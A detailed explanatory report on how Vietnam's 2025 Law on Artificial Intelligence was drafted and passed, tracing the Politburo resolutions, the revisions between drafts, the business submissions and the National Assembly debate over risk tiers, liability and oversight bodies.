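# How Vietnam drafted and adopted its 2025 Law on Artificial Intelligence

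## Why Vietnam decided on a separate AI law

On 10 December 2025 Vietnam's National Assembly passed Law No. 134/2025/QH15 on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Law), the country's first separate law on AI. The law has been in force since 1 March 2026.

Article 1 of *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (Quốc hội [National Assembly], 2025) covers the research, development, provision, deployment and use of AI systems in Vietnam, the rights and duties of the people and organisations involved, and the state's management of the field. It excludes AI work that serves only defence, security or government cryptography.

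In June 2025 the Assembly passed a law on the digital technology industry that included a chapter on AI, to take effect on 1 January 2026. Three months after the vote, before companies had to comply with the chapter, the Ministry of Science and Technology (the Ministry) announced a separate AI law.

### How Vietnam makes a law

Vietnam is a one-party state, and its major laws tend to start in the Communist Party. The Politburo, the Party's leading body, adopts a resolution that sets goals and tasks. State bodies then turn the resolution into statutes and decrees, a process usually called "institutionalising" in Vietnam. The Politburo gives its instructions to the Party's own groups inside the Government and the National Assembly, which link the Party to the state.

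State bodies then take over. The Standing Committee, the permanent body of the National Assembly, decides which bills go into the year's legislative programme. A ministry writes the draft and invites comments, and the Ministry of Justice appraises the draft. The Government then adopts it as its own bill and sends it to the Assembly with a formal submission. The Assembly committee responsible for the subject examines the bill and writes a verification report. The Standing Committee discusses the bill, deputies debate it in plenary, the drafters revise it, and the plenary votes.

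The Law on Promulgation of Legal Documents (Law No. 64/2025/QH15), new in 2025, governs how quickly a bill can become law. It requires a drafting ministry to leave a draft open for public comment for at least 20 days, down from 60 under the previous law. The Assembly can normally debate and pass a bill in one session, and can use a second for complicated bills. A ministry could therefore legally go from a published draft to a vote within a few months.

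The AI bill moved at about that speed. The appraisal by the Ministry of Justice (Bộ Tư pháp), *Báo cáo thẩm định dự án Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), is dated 18 October 2025, two days before the public consultation closed, so it cannot have considered the last comments. The submission by the Government (Chính phủ), *Tờ trình dự án, dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), is dated 7 November, in the third week of the Assembly's tenth session, which ran from 20 October to 12 December. Deputies passed the law on 10 December, 33 days after the date on the submission and two days before the session ended.

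### What the Politburo asked for in Resolution 57

The Party document behind the AI Law is Resolution 57, on breakthroughs in science, technology, innovation and national digital transformation. The resolution, *Nghị quyết số 57-NQ/TW* (2024) by the Politburo (Bộ Chính trị), is dated 22 December 2024 and signed by General Secretary Tô Lâm. It mentions AI often, nearly always as something to develop.

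The Politburo wanted Vietnam to be among the top three countries in Southeast Asia for AI research and development by 2030. It listed AI among the technologies the country should gradually master, along with semiconductors, quantum technology and 5G and 6G networks. It also made AI a priority field for a new investment fund for strategic industries. It called for specialised AI schools and training centres, special terms to attract leading scientists from home and abroad, and wide use of AI built on big data in important sectors. It also wanted Vietnam to cooperate on AI research with more advanced countries and take an active part in writing international rules and standards for new technologies.

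The passages on law-making are more general but more relevant to what came later. The Politburo described institutions, meaning laws and the bodies that apply them, as a precondition for everything else and said they had to "go one step ahead". It told lawmakers to stop banning whatever they could not manage. It asked for trials in which companies could test new technology under state supervision, and for exemption from liability when such a trial caused economic loss for objective reasons. Regulators elsewhere call such an arrangement a sandbox, and the Ministry wrote one into its AI draft the following autumn.

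The Politburo did not ask for an AI law in Resolution 57, or even for a legal framework specific to AI. It listed the legislation that needed urgent amendment as the laws on science and technology, investment, public investment, procurement, the state budget, public assets, intellectual property and tax. AI is not on the list, although the list ends in an ellipsis, so the Politburo did not mean it to be complete. Later statements that the AI Law carries out Party policy are accurate in a broad sense, but the state chose a separate statute after the resolution, and a chapter in another law would have satisfied the resolution's wording equally well.

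The resolution did contain a deadline. The Politburo told the Government's Party committee to work with the Assembly's Party group to turn the resolution's policies fully into law, and to "basically" complete the task within 2025. It also set up a central steering committee under the General Secretary and ordered progress reports every six months. A minister responsible for a technology bill therefore had a strong reason to finish it by the end of the year, which probably explains more of the AI Law's timetable than any event in AI.

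Four months later, the Politburo addressed legislation again in *Nghị quyết số 66-NQ/TW* (2025), a resolution of 30 April 2025 on reforming how the country makes and enforces its laws. Its opening assessment was that Vietnam had built a relatively coherent body of law covering basically every area of social life. The drafters of the AI bill would later argue that existing law did not yet provide such coherent coverage of AI.

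### The AI chapter of June 2025

The first attempt to fill that gap was Chapter IV of the Digital Technology Industry Law (Law No. 71/2025/QH15), which the Assembly passed on 14 June 2025. The law is industrial policy, dealing with digital technology companies and their incentives, semiconductors, and digital assets. Only one short chapter covers AI.

The chapter begins with principles for developing, providing, deploying and using AI systems, then singles out two kinds of system for closer management. High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm health, human rights, public order or the lawful interests of people and organisations. High-impact systems are, roughly, multi-purpose systems with many users, many parameters and large volumes of data. Because this second category depends mostly on size and spread, a large chatbot could fall into it without anyone having shown it to be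 dangerous. The chapter also requires identifying marks on AI-generated digital products, and it leaves much of the detail to later rules.

Huu Tuan Nguyen and Alex Do, writing for the law firm Baker McKenzie in the autumn of 2025, counted Vietnam among the first countries in Southeast Asia with specific legal provisions on AI. Before the chapter, the Ministry had relied only on guidance, releasing the country's first guidelines on responsible AI in June 2024. The chapter turned some of that guidance into law. Nguyen and Do called its provisions "initial", which is fair because companies still needed implementing rules to know in detail what they would have to do.

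### From a chapter to a law of its own

In late August 2025, according to Baker McKenzie, the Government assigned the Ministry to draft a separate AI law. This is the earliest clear instruction for such a law, and it came about ten weeks after the Assembly had voted for the chapter. On 28 August, the Standing Committee changed that year's list of bills through *Resolution 97/2025/UBTVQH15 adjustments to the 2025 Legislative Program* (2025). The AI bill most likely entered the programme in late August, but this is only an inference from the timing, since the Standing Committee could have added the bill in a separate decision.

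The plan became public on 15 September, when Minister of Science and Technology Nguyen Manh Hung told a conference in Hanoi that Vietnam would update its 2021 national AI strategy and issue an AI law by the end of the year. VGP, the Government's news service, reported the announcement in *Viet Nam to enact AI law in 2025* (2025). The conference had more weight than an industry event because its hosts were the Ho Chi Minh National Academy of Politics, which trains senior officials, and the ministries of Public Security, National Defence, and Science and Technology, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam set to pass AI law and updated strategy by year end*. The Minister of Public Security co-chaired it. Its theme was AI's "unlimited power" and "unpredictable challenges".

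Hung argued that Vietnam needed a comprehensive legal framework and that the law would also have symbolic value. Khanh Chi (2025) reported in *AI law to be enacted in 2025* that he said the law would be a declaration as well as a legal framework. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, in *Vietnam's AI Push* (2025), reported the remark slightly differently, as a description of the new AI strategy and the country's commitment to embrace AI. Whichever document he meant, Hung was presenting the law and the strategy together as signals of national ambition, and a chapter in an industry law would have been a poor signal.

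Eleven days later Hung's deputy, Bui Hoang Phuong, gave more detail about the law at AI4VN, an annual AI event run by the newspaper VnExpress. Truong Thanh (2025), in *The Ministry of Science and Technology continues to complete the legal framework*, reported that Phuong promised risk-based management, strict oversight of high-risk systems, labels that tell users when they are dealing with AI, and preferential policies for research and development. Phuong said that humans should keep the final decision in education, health care and finance, and that the law would make Vietnam one of the few countries with a comprehensive framework for AI. He was more careful about dates than Hung, who had spoken of issuing the law by the end of 2025. Phuong spoke of submitting it to the Assembly by then. He also mentioned that the Ministry was using AI in its own work, including drafting legal regulations.

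Lê Hồng Việt, who runs the cloud subsidiary of the Vietnamese technology group FPT, offered some support from business at the same event. He listed an incomplete legal framework among the country's weaknesses in AI, along with patchy infrastructure, a shortage of skilled people and modest research spending. His proposed plan for 2025 to 2030 focused on people, infrastructure, products and ecosystems, with no separate heading for law. His remarks are evidence that a large company saw a gap in the legal framework, but they were hardly a demand for a new statute within three months.

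Lawyers at Baker McKenzie gave a more practical account of the Ministry's reasoning. A single regime could protect rights, provide for security, help competitiveness and close gaps in existing laws. It would also unify oversight, because the new law would repeal the AI provisions of the Digital Technology Industry Law. The lawyers added that the Ministry had "rushed" out its draft, which included a national AI commission, a development fund, rules for general-purpose AI models and duties for each party in the supply chain. Perhaps the strongest reason for a separate law is that new institutions and a fund fit more easily there than in one chapter of an industry statute.

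National Assembly Chairman Tran Thanh Man gave the most direct explanation of why a chapter was not enough when the Standing Committee discussed the bill on 17 November. According to VietnamPlus' *NA Standing Committee debates draft Law on Artificial Intelligence*, he acknowledged that the Digital Technology Industry Law already had a chapter on AI, but thought the country still needed a comprehensive framework to help people research, develop, deploy and use AI and to support a whole AI ecosystem. He said AI could drive the economy and strengthen defence and security if people applied it responsibly, and that timely rules were necessary to manage the risks and protect human rights. The drafters made a similar point in the bill, writing that existing legislation did not yet fully cover the questions AI raised about governance, ethics and safety.

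This is an argument about scope. In VietnamPlus' account, Man did not identify an article of the chapter that was wrong or a harm that it would fail to prevent. Nobody could yet cite experience with the chapter, because it would not take effect for another six weeks. The officials who spoke for the separate law all relied on the word "comprehensive", which is persuasive only to someone who already accepts that AI needs a full statute.

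There was a reasonable case for waiting. The Government could have issued the implementing rules, let the chapter operate for a year or two, and then legislated with some knowledge of which duties worked and which systems caused trouble. A chapter is also easier to amend than a full law with its own commission and fund, which matters in a field that changes this fast. And companies that had begun to prepare for January 2026 now had to study a second set of rules. Public reservations were narrower. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie and the Assembly's science committee both assumed there would be a separate law, but the lawyers warned that the fast timetable made outside comments more important, and the committee wanted the bill checked against other statutes.

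The Ministry's side can fairly answer the case for waiting by arguing that, once the Government had decided it wanted a full AI law, every month of delay would have left companies investing in compliance with rules that were about to disappear. On this view, it was better to replace the chapter before it took effect, and the Ministry planned accordingly. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam draft AI law for consultation released* (2025) explained that, under the draft the Ministry opened for comment, the new law would enter into force on 1 January 2026, the day the chapter was due to take effect.

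The switch would also have given companies more time, whether or not the Ministry intended it. Under the same draft, the prohibitions and the sandbox were to apply only from January 2027. The duties for high-risk systems were to apply from July 2027, a year and a half after the chapter's planned start.

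## The October 2025 drafts and the public consultation

The Ministry opened its draft of the AI Law for public comment from 29 September to 20 October 2025, according to *Vietnam*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation. This was barely longer than the legal minimum of 20 days, and the Ministry kept rewriting the bill during the consultation. It labelled one draft v2.0 on 6 October and another v5.0 on 10 October, which implies two more versions in between.

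Commenters struggled to keep up with the successive drafts. DFDL's *Vietnam* (2025), a law firm's note to clients dated 15 October, still describes the September text. Trần Vũ Hà Minh's *Ý kiến đóng góp về dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, a submission from FPT Software, cites the 10 October text in a footnote but uses article numbers from the second draft. Lexcomm Vietnam's *Ý kiến đóng góp về dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), a submission from another law firm, labels the 10 October text "Draft 2", so the firm's lawyers apparently did not know of the versions in between.

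The September text was also longer. *Nation to supervise artificial intelligence systems by four risk levels*, an article from the legal information company LuatVietnam, places the September text's rules on violations in Articles 63 and 64, while both October drafts end at Article 56. The Ministry had therefore cut or merged at least eight articles within a week of opening the consultation.

The published copy of the second draft shows both the new wording and the wording it replaced in many clauses. For example, the earlier wording required providers of high-risk systems to keep activity logs for at least three years, while the new wording left the period to the Government.

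### What the fifth draft provided

The fifth draft has seven chapters and 56 articles. It carries the heading of the Quốc hội, the National Assembly, because Vietnamese ministries format a bill to look like the finished law. But Article 55 still contains a bracketed note for the drafters to list the other laws that need amending.

Article 10 sorted AI systems into four risk levels. Unacceptable-risk systems could do serious and irreparable harm to human rights, national security or public order, or served purposes the law already prohibited. High-risk systems could do significant harm to life, health, lawful rights or important public interests. Medium-risk systems could deceive or manipulate people who did not realise they were dealing with AI. All other systems were low-risk. Providers and importers had to classify their own systems before putting them on the market, and unsure providers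 could ask the Ministry for a legally binding confirmation.

Article 14 banned AI in the top risk level. It prohibited deliberate manipulation that takes away people's autonomy and harms them, exploitation of vulnerable groups, fake content that seriously endangers public order or national security, and AI intended to oppose the Vietnamese state. It also prohibited social scoring, by public bodies or companies, that leads to unfavourable or unfair treatment in unrelated parts of a person's life. The last ban covered large facial recognition databases built by unlawfully and indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or surveillance cameras, so an agency with a legal basis for mass collection would not have broken it.

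Most of the duties applied to high-risk systems: risk management, data quality controls, human oversight, automatic logs, registration in a national database and a conformity assessment. An approved body would have to certify some of these systems before launch, while for others the provider could do the assessment itself and sign a declaration. The Prime Minister would list the systems in each group, so a company could not tell from the bill alone which kind of assessment its system would need.

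Articles 20 to 22 covered general-purpose AI models. Developers and providers had to assess risks, publish basic information about what a model could do and where it might fail, keep technical files, give customers the documents they needed for their own compliance, and make AI-generated content identifiable. Open-source models were exempt from some of these duties. A business that built a product on someone else's model could not use that as grounds for reducing its responsibility.

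Extra duties applied to models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough that harm from them could spread widely through the economy or across borders. A model qualified if it had high-impact capabilities, if its size, computing power or range of uses passed a threshold that the Government would set, or if the National AI Committee designated it. Its provider had to test it against deliberate attacks, monitor its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against intrusion. The authorities could suspend the model or ban it from the Vietnamese market if the provider did not comply.

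Under Article 7, the Prime Minister would chair the Committee and the Ministry would serve as its permanent office. The Committee would settle major questions of strategy, coordinate the ministries and resolve disputes over which of them was in charge.

Articles 46 to 48 set out who would pay when AI caused harm. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems would bear strict liability, so a victim would not have to prove fault. The Ministry placed this liability under an existing Civil Code category, damage from "sources of extreme danger". But a company could escape liability by proving that it had applied all the required risk management measures. In practice, this is closer to a reversed burden of proof than to ordinary strict liability.

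A court could presume that the AI system had caused the damage, but only after the claimant had proved the damage and a link to the system's operation. In the second draft, the claimant had to prove the damage and show that the claim was reasonable, which is probably easier for someone with no access to the technology. If nobody could establish which party was at fault, the developer, provider and deployer would be jointly liable and could settle their shares afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems also had to carry liability insurance or an equivalent financial guarantee.

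Article 56 kept the January 2026 start date and the later dates for the bans, the sandbox and the high-risk duties. It gave the Government six months to establish the Committee, open a national AI development fund and issue guidance. High-risk systems already in use had a further two years to comply. The Ministry did not delay the liability rules or the duties for general-purpose models. Read literally, the draft would have made companies strictly liable from January 2026, with a defence that depended on measures they did not have to take until July 2027.

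### What the Ministry took from the EU AI Act

Much of this structure comes from the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie compared the September draft with the EU law and found the same four-level approach to risk, a similar division of duties between providers and deployers, and rules for general-purpose models that drew "heavily" on EU concepts. The fifth draft also follows the EU definition of an AI system almost phrase by phrase, describing a machine-based system with varying levels of autonomy that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring and scraping faces also have close counterparts in the EU law.

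The Ministry changed the EU's method of defining risk categories more than the categories themselves. EU legislators listed high-risk uses in an annex to the Act, whereas the Ministry left the list to the Prime Minister and the computing threshold for systemic risk to the Government. Baker McKenzie thought lists that the authorities could update would be usefully flexible. But this would also create uncertainty for companies, since the most important boundaries in the law would be set later and could be changed without a vote in the Assembly.

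Other parts of the draft had no real EU model. It included rules on compensation for victims and a development fund, neither of which is in the EU AI Act. It also provided for state-funded computing infrastructure, vouchers to help small companies use AI, and preference for domestic products in public procurement. Baker McKenzie noted that its principles gave unusual weight to national sovereignty and cultural preservation. The draft combined European-style safety rules with a continuation of the industrial policy behind the Digital Technology Industry Law.

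### What changed between the drafts

The drafters dropped some of the EU's stricter ideas within the first week. According to DFDL, Article 11 of the September draft barred police from using real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places except in narrowly approved cases of serious crime. Digital Policy Alert also recorded a ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education. Neither ban appears in the second or fifth draft. Both October texts excluded systems used only for defence and security, so the ban on live identification would probably have mattered most for ordinary policing. Removing it left the authorities considerably more freedom there.

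The fifth draft also weakened individuals' rights over automated decisions. According to a separate Digital Policy Alert entry, the September draft required providers of high-risk systems to let people request human review of automated decisions. Under the fifth draft, people affected by a high-risk system could ask for a reasonable explanation of its decision but could not require a person to reconsider it. A separate rule barred state bodies from making fully automated decisions that directly affected someone's rights, unless a sectoral law allowed them.

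The provisions on fines changed in a similar way. Baker McKenzie reported that, under the consultation draft, a large organisation that committed a serious violation could be fined a percentage of its global revenue from the previous year. The second draft contains no such fine, in either its new wording or the wording it replaced. Like the fifth draft, it leaves violations and penalties to the Government. The Ministry had therefore dropped the idea by 6 October. However, *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms* (Dinh, 2025) reported that the November bill included fines of up to 2% of global revenue for repeat violations involving banned systems.

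The drafts changed the membership rules for the National AI Committee twice. The earlier wording called for a "suitable" share of experts, scientists and business representatives, including trade associations and start-ups. The second draft added a requirement that at least 30% of members come from outside the state. Four days later, the fifth draft dropped both this minimum and the mention of associations and start-ups, so the Government could comply by appointing one professor and one executive. The seats had some practical value because the Committee could designate a model as a systemic risk.

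Ministries' roles changed in the four days between the second and fifth drafts. The second draft described the role of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, in one sentence. The fifth gave it eight tasks, including running the AI infrastructure for state management and security, setting up security AI laboratories and controlling access to data in administrative systems. The Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism lost a clause that had put it in charge of AI in the press, publishing and media. Changes this specific suggest negotiation between ministries, although the drafts do not record who asked for them.

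Some of the revisions eased requirements on companies. Article 30 of the second draft required high-risk systems in key sectors to store and process their data in Vietnam, unless a law or treaty provided otherwise. The fifth draft left data transfers to existing data law. Dinh credited the November text with removing data localisation, but the explicit requirement was already gone by 10 October. The Ministry also deleted the requirement that providers of general-purpose models have an intellectual property policy. It limited impact assessments to the public sector, whereas the second draft had also required them for private companies with high-risk systems.

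The fifth draft tightened some rules. Liability insurance for high-risk systems, previously encouraged, became compulsory. Under the second draft, only foreign providers of high-risk systems had to appoint a representative in Vietnam. Under the fifth, those providers needed a Vietnamese legal entity or agent, and foreign companies with medium-risk systems needed a representative or contact point. A global company's chatbot could easily be classed as medium-risk.

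### The VCCI workshop and the submissions

On 15 October, the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry (VCCI), which represents business, held a workshop on the draft. The Ministry and the National Assembly's Committee on Science, Technology and Environment co-organised it, according to VCCI (2025). Companies could therefore address the drafters and legislators together, but the committee's deputy chairman, Tran Van Khai, opened the event by saying it was urgent to submit the law for approval at the next session.

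Dau Anh Tuan, who heads VCCI's legal department, broadly supported the draft. He thought it came close to many international standards despite the short drafting time, and he accepted strict liability for high-risk systems. He wanted the Ministry to explain how the insurance would work, where liability would end and how the parties would divide the risk. He also asked for fewer administrative barriers, especially for small companies and start-ups, and for serious investment in data and computing power.

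FPT Software concentrated on classification. Trần Vũ Hà Minh, its lead adviser on responsible AI, warned that self-assessment under Article 13 of the second draft could become a heavy burden for companies handling many systems. In its submission, the company asked the Ministry to define the "technical file", let companies hire outside assessors, and accept a short notification instead of a licence for suspected high-risk systems. It also asked for a date for the Prime Minister's high-risk list under Article 14 and guidance on technical standards. Under Article 16, it wanted developers to have duties that matched those of providers and deployers, even though a software company might often be the developer itself.

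These points also applied to the fifth draft, where the technical file remained undefined and the general high-risk duties still fell on providers and deployers. The request for a transition period of 12 to 18 months was less necessary, because both October drafts already gave existing high-risk systems 24 months. FPT Software's position on imports was harder to follow, because the company complained that the bill set no limits on importing AI systems, then recommended light procedures to avoid obstructing imports.

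Lexcomm Vietnam went through the 10 October text in more detail and often asked for something closer to the EU law. This was a practical request, because many of the EU provisions it cited narrow a company's obligations. Its main points were:

- **Article 12, on transparency:** the Government should consult experts on labelling rules and consider invisible watermarks, as the EU does. People seeking an explanation needed to know whom to ask and how long an answer would take.
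- **Article 14, on bans:** "loss of autonomy" and "harm" needed criteria, and Vietnamese law had no definition of social credit scoring. The ban on fake content should target the people who use AI to make or spread it.
- **Articles 11, 15 and 16, on classification and high-risk systems:** only systems on or near the Prime Minister's list should need self-assessment, and the list should name specific uses, like the EU annex. Human oversight should apply only to decisions with legal or seriously harmful effects.
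- **Article 22, on systemic risk:** the definition should follow international practice, for which Lexcomm again cited the EU.
- **Article 45, on inspections:** inspectors should have to protect trade secrets and intellectual property.
- **Articles 54 and 56, on timing:** general-purpose models should get the same transition periods as high-risk systems.

Lexcomm also noticed that the Ministry used the word "importer" in Articles 11 and 24 without defining it. The second draft had defined it, so the drafters had evidently deleted the definition but kept the term. The firm also asked whether providers could now choose their own labelling methods, since Article 12 no longer required the Government to regulate them. This concern was partly mistaken, because Article 51 still required it. However, Article 51 left out the September draft's promise that the Government would set "reasonable" exemptions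 from labelling.

LuatVietnam, a company with its own AI assistant for questions about Vietnamese law, also made a submission. In *Góp ý Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, its director, Trần Văn Trí (2025), asked for more flexible pre-market checks under Article 18 so that they would not delay launches. He wanted Article 12(2) to specify how much use of AI makes a label necessary, and Article 6(4) to divide intellectual property rights between developers, providers and deployers. He also proposed that AI products be required to cite the sources of their knowledge so that users could check it. That would suit a publisher of legal texts but would be much harder for a general chatbot, whose answers often cannot be traced to particular documents.

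In its summary of the discussion, VCCI attributed four proposals to "many opinions": clearer intellectual property boundaries, labelling guidance, flexible pre-market checks and citation of sources. LuatVietnam's slides list the same four proposals. The summary is therefore weak evidence of how widely businesses shared these concerns, though others at the discussion may well have agreed.

Public submissions from foreign technology companies, civil society groups and other ministries are hard to find. Lexcomm came closest to representing foreign suppliers, warning that unusual labelling rules would burden multinational providers and make Vietnam less competitive. None of the three written submissions discussed at length how the bill would affect workers or people under surveillance, and none mentioned the removal of the bans on live biometric identification and emotion recognition.

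A point-by-point reply from the Ministry is also hard to find. In its report on the consultation, LuatVietnam said Deputy Minister Pham Duc Long had described plans to strengthen data and computing infrastructure, train people and help smaller companies adopt AI. Those plans addressed VCCI's call for investment, but not the requests to change particular articles.

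## The November 2025 bill and the National Assembly debate

The Government's submission to the National Assembly is dated 7 November 2025, four weeks after the fifth draft. In those weeks the drafters cut the bill from 56 articles to 36 but increased the chapters from seven to eight. The Assembly's library keeps two successive texts from the session under one entry, Quốc hội's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo lần 1, 2* (2025), so the drafters apparently kept revising the bill after it reached the Assembly.

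### What had changed since the fifth draft

The November bill kept the four risk levels and still banned systems in the highest one. According to VietNamNet, providers would still classify their own systems before release and be responsible for the accuracy of the classification. They would have to notify the Ministry of any system they classified as medium or high risk.

The description of that top category may have become narrower. VJST's *The Law on Artificial Intelligence must ensure four key pillars* (2025), an article in the Ministry's journal, gave four signs of an unacceptable-risk system: it is intended for an act that the law already prohibits; it uses fake or simulated people and events to deceive or manipulate, causing serious harm; it exploits vulnerable groups; or it creates or spreads fake content that threatens national security or public order. Neither VJST nor VietNamNet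 mentioned social scoring or facial recognition databases, which the fifth draft had banned by name. Their summaries may be incomplete, but dropping those bans would have been consistent with the October revisions, in which the Ministry removed the limits on live facial recognition and emotion recognition.

The November bill kept strict liability for high-risk AI, again under the category of "sources of extreme danger", but the defence seems to have changed. Under the fifth draft, in October, a company could escape liability by proving that it had applied all the required risk management measures. VietNamNet mentioned only the exemptions in civil law, which for this kind of damage mainly cover force majeure, emergencies and harm that victims deliberately bring on themselves. If there were no other exemptions, the November bill was harder on companies than the fifth draft, because careful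 compliance would no longer have protected them.

The Ministry moved in the opposite direction on general-purpose AI models. Dinh reported that the new text cut their compliance duties and removed registration requirements for foreign providers. Some duties may have remained. The Assembly's library indexed the bill's texts under "rủi ro hệ thống" (systemic risk), the fifth draft's term for the danger from the most powerful models. However, a catalogue keyword is weak evidence that the category was still in the bill.

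Both October drafts had left penalties to the Government, but the November bill set a maximum administrative fine of 2 billion dong (about US$76,000) for organisations and half that for individuals. For serious violations, an organisation could pay up to 2% of its revenue from the previous year. VietNamNet reported that repeat offenders could pay up to 2% of global revenue, and Dinh linked this higher fine specifically to banned systems. The Ministry had therefore brought back a limited form of the fine on global revenue that it had dropped by early October. The percentages mattered far more than the fixed amounts, because 2% of revenue exceeds 2 billion dong for any organisation with annual revenue above 100 billion dong (roughly US$3.8 million).

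The planned start date also moved from 1 January to 1 March 2026. This weakened one of the arguments for speed, because the June chapter could now apply for two months before the new law repealed it, unless the Assembly suspended it.

### The Standing Committee on 17 November

Minister Nguyen Manh Hung presented the bill to the Standing Committee on 17 November. The Assembly's Committee on Science, Technology and Environment (the science committee) completed its verification report, No. 4439, the same day, ten days after the date on the Government's submission.

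Hung called the bill a framework law, flexible enough to keep up with the technology. He said that AI must serve people, not replace them, and that people must oversee AI in important decisions. The Government's submission argued that the law was urgent because of new dangers, including deepfakes used for fraud and defamation. It also cited autonomous weapons, although the bill excluded defence from its scope.

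National Assembly Chairman Tran Thanh Man, who had argued at the same meeting that the June chapter was not enough, set four requirements for the law. It should promote innovation, protect human rights, manage AI according to risk, and combine international cooperation with control over national data. Man called the risk classification "a creative highlight", though the Ministry had taken the four levels from the EU. He told the drafters to make the bill workable and avoid overlap with sector-specific laws. He said Vietnam should "build, review, upgrade, and learn as we go".

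Vice Chairman Tran Quang Phuong wanted risk-based rules that suited Vietnamese conditions, with the Government coordinating and the ministries managing their own fields. He also warned that heavy use of AI tools could affect people's thinking, especially children's.

The science committee began with the policy behind the bill. Its members thought the stated aim of "balance" between management and development was unclear because it implied that the two were opposed, and they asked the Ministry to write "harmonise" instead. The request was easy to grant because it altered no one's duties, and the Ministry may have accepted it within four days. VJST's English reports used "balances" for Hung's bill on 17 November and "harmonises" on 21 November.

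Vice Chairman Le Minh Hoan closed the discussion by thanking the drafters and the science committee for their work in a limited time. The Standing Committee agreed to send the bill to the full Assembly and made the drafting agency responsible for the quality of the revisions. Most deputies had not yet heard the Government present the bill, but Man had already confirmed, according to Việt Nam News, that he expected the Assembly to adopt it during the current session.

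### The sittings of 21 and 27 November

Hung presented the bill to the full Assembly on the morning of 21 November, according to VJST's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nguyen Thanh Hai, who chairs the science committee, then presented the verification report. Deputies discussed the bill in groups the same day, so they had at most a few hours to consider the committee's findings before speaking. The plenary debate took place on 27 November, though at least one online policy tracker gives that as the date of the bill's introduction. An amended investment law and a law on thrift and waste were also on that day's agenda, according to Việt Nam News' *Lawmakers discuss governance framework tailored to AI sector* (2025).

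Việt Nam News' *National Assembly sets legal framework to guide responsible AI growth* (2025) reported strong support for an AI law among deputies in the group discussions, where speakers worried that Vietnam would fall behind without one. To Ai Vang, a deputy from Can Tho, made the fullest case, arguing that the ambitious targets in Party resolutions needed a legal basis. These included a digital economy worth about 20% of GDP and at least five world-class digital technology companies. She also wanted the rules to fit international and regional norms so that Vietnamese companies could cooperate abroad.

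Vang's argument would have justified almost any AI law. The deputies and committee members who examined the text had many objections, although press accounts record none who opposed the whole bill.

Those accounts also record no direct reply from Hung to any deputy, though his presentation had already addressed some of the issues. According to the People's Army Newspaper (2025), he spoke of broad consensus on the law's urgency in his report to the Assembly on 10 December, just before the vote.

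### Overlap with other laws and the role of decrees

The most persistent complaint was that the bill overlapped with other laws. The science committee considered it generally consistent with the Constitution and the legal system but wanted clearer boundaries with the Data Law, the Law on Science, Technology and Innovation, and the Digital Technology Industry Law. It also asked the drafters to check the bill against the Civil Code and the laws on product quality and technical standards. Copyright in AI-generated works needed particular attention because the Assembly was amending the Intellectual Property Law at the same session. The committee also pointed to the UN convention on cybercrime, which countries had signed in Hanoi less than a month earlier.

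Nguyen Thi Tuyet Nga, a deputy from Quang Tri, raised the same problem in the group discussions. She asked for clearer definitions so that the rules on AI research would not duplicate those in the Law on Science, Technology and Innovation. Hung said in his presentation that the bill would take over the AI provisions of the Digital Technology Industry Law and repeal them. This would remove the overlap with that law but not the others.

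The science committee accepted the idea of a framework law, and Man had said that the Government would write the detailed rules. Some committee members still expected that the Assembly would soon have to amend the law because AI was changing so quickly. This was a fair criticism of the approach, since the main advantage of leaving details to decrees is that the law itself can go longer without amendment.

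Others proposed that the AI Law serve as a foundation, with a separate AI chapter in each law on a field such as health care or transport. Specialists could then write rules for problems they understood. But Vietnam was about to repeal a chapter of this kind, and the proposal would have created many more.

### Who and what the law should cover

The science committee thought the bill's scope was already broad but recommended broadening it further, with rules for intermediaries and for the risks from platforms and foundation models (general-purpose AI models). Dinh reported the November cuts as a relief for companies, whereas the committee saw weak coverage of the same suppliers as a risk. The committee had the better argument if a fault in one large model can spread to every product built on it, but restoring the duties would have brought back much of the burden the Ministry had just removed.

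The committee also asked for rules on training, research, development and internal testing. The fifth draft, Quốc hội's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), had exempted such work when it took place entirely inside an organisation. The committee reasoned that a high-risk system could cause a serious technical failure or a security breach before its release. But a full set of duties for internal experiments would have heavily burdened a small laboratory, and nothing in the reports indicates that the committee proposed a size threshold.

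Hai also asked for a separate section on the use of AI in training, research and innovation. She gave protein design and the discovery of new materials as examples of what the bill did not cover.

The committee wanted less regulation before AI systems launched. *Developing the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (Ninh, 2025) gives the most detailed account of its verification report. The committee found the requirements for technical files and operating logs too detailed and asked the Government to cut those that merely listed documents. It wanted the law to "shift strongly to ex-post supervision", with inspectors relying on technical standards and investigating systems already in use. At VCCI's October workshop, which the committee co-organised, businesses had asked for more flexible checks before launch, so the proposal may have come from there.

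This would have made products quicker to launch, but the state would have needed enough skilled inspectors to find problems later. More people could also have been harmed before anyone noticed a fault. Some of them would have received compensation under the bill's strict liability rules, provided they could link the damage to the system.

### The National AI Committee and the development fund

The bill kept the National AI Committee to direct AI strategy across the ministries, with the Ministry leading implementation. Nga argued that the bill did not explain the committee's legal status, powers, structure or way of working, or authorise the Government to settle these matters by decree. This was a serious criticism because a framework law can leave out such details only if someone else has the authority to supply them.

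She also asked the drafters to show that Vietnam needed the National AI Committee, given the Party's instructions to streamline the state. Vietnam had merged ministries and provinces earlier in 2025 to reduce the number of state bodies. The strongest argument for the committee was that somebody had to settle disputes between the several ministries with a claim to regulate AI, but the Prime Minister could already do that.

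Deputies also wanted clearer rules on the AI development fund, according to Nam Anh (2025) in *The draft Artificial Intelligence Law is to be adjusted*, which does not name the speakers or detail their proposals. In Resolution 57, the Politburo had called for an investment fund for strategic industries that would also give priority to AI, so one obvious question was how the two funds would relate.

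### Prohibited acts, labels and liability

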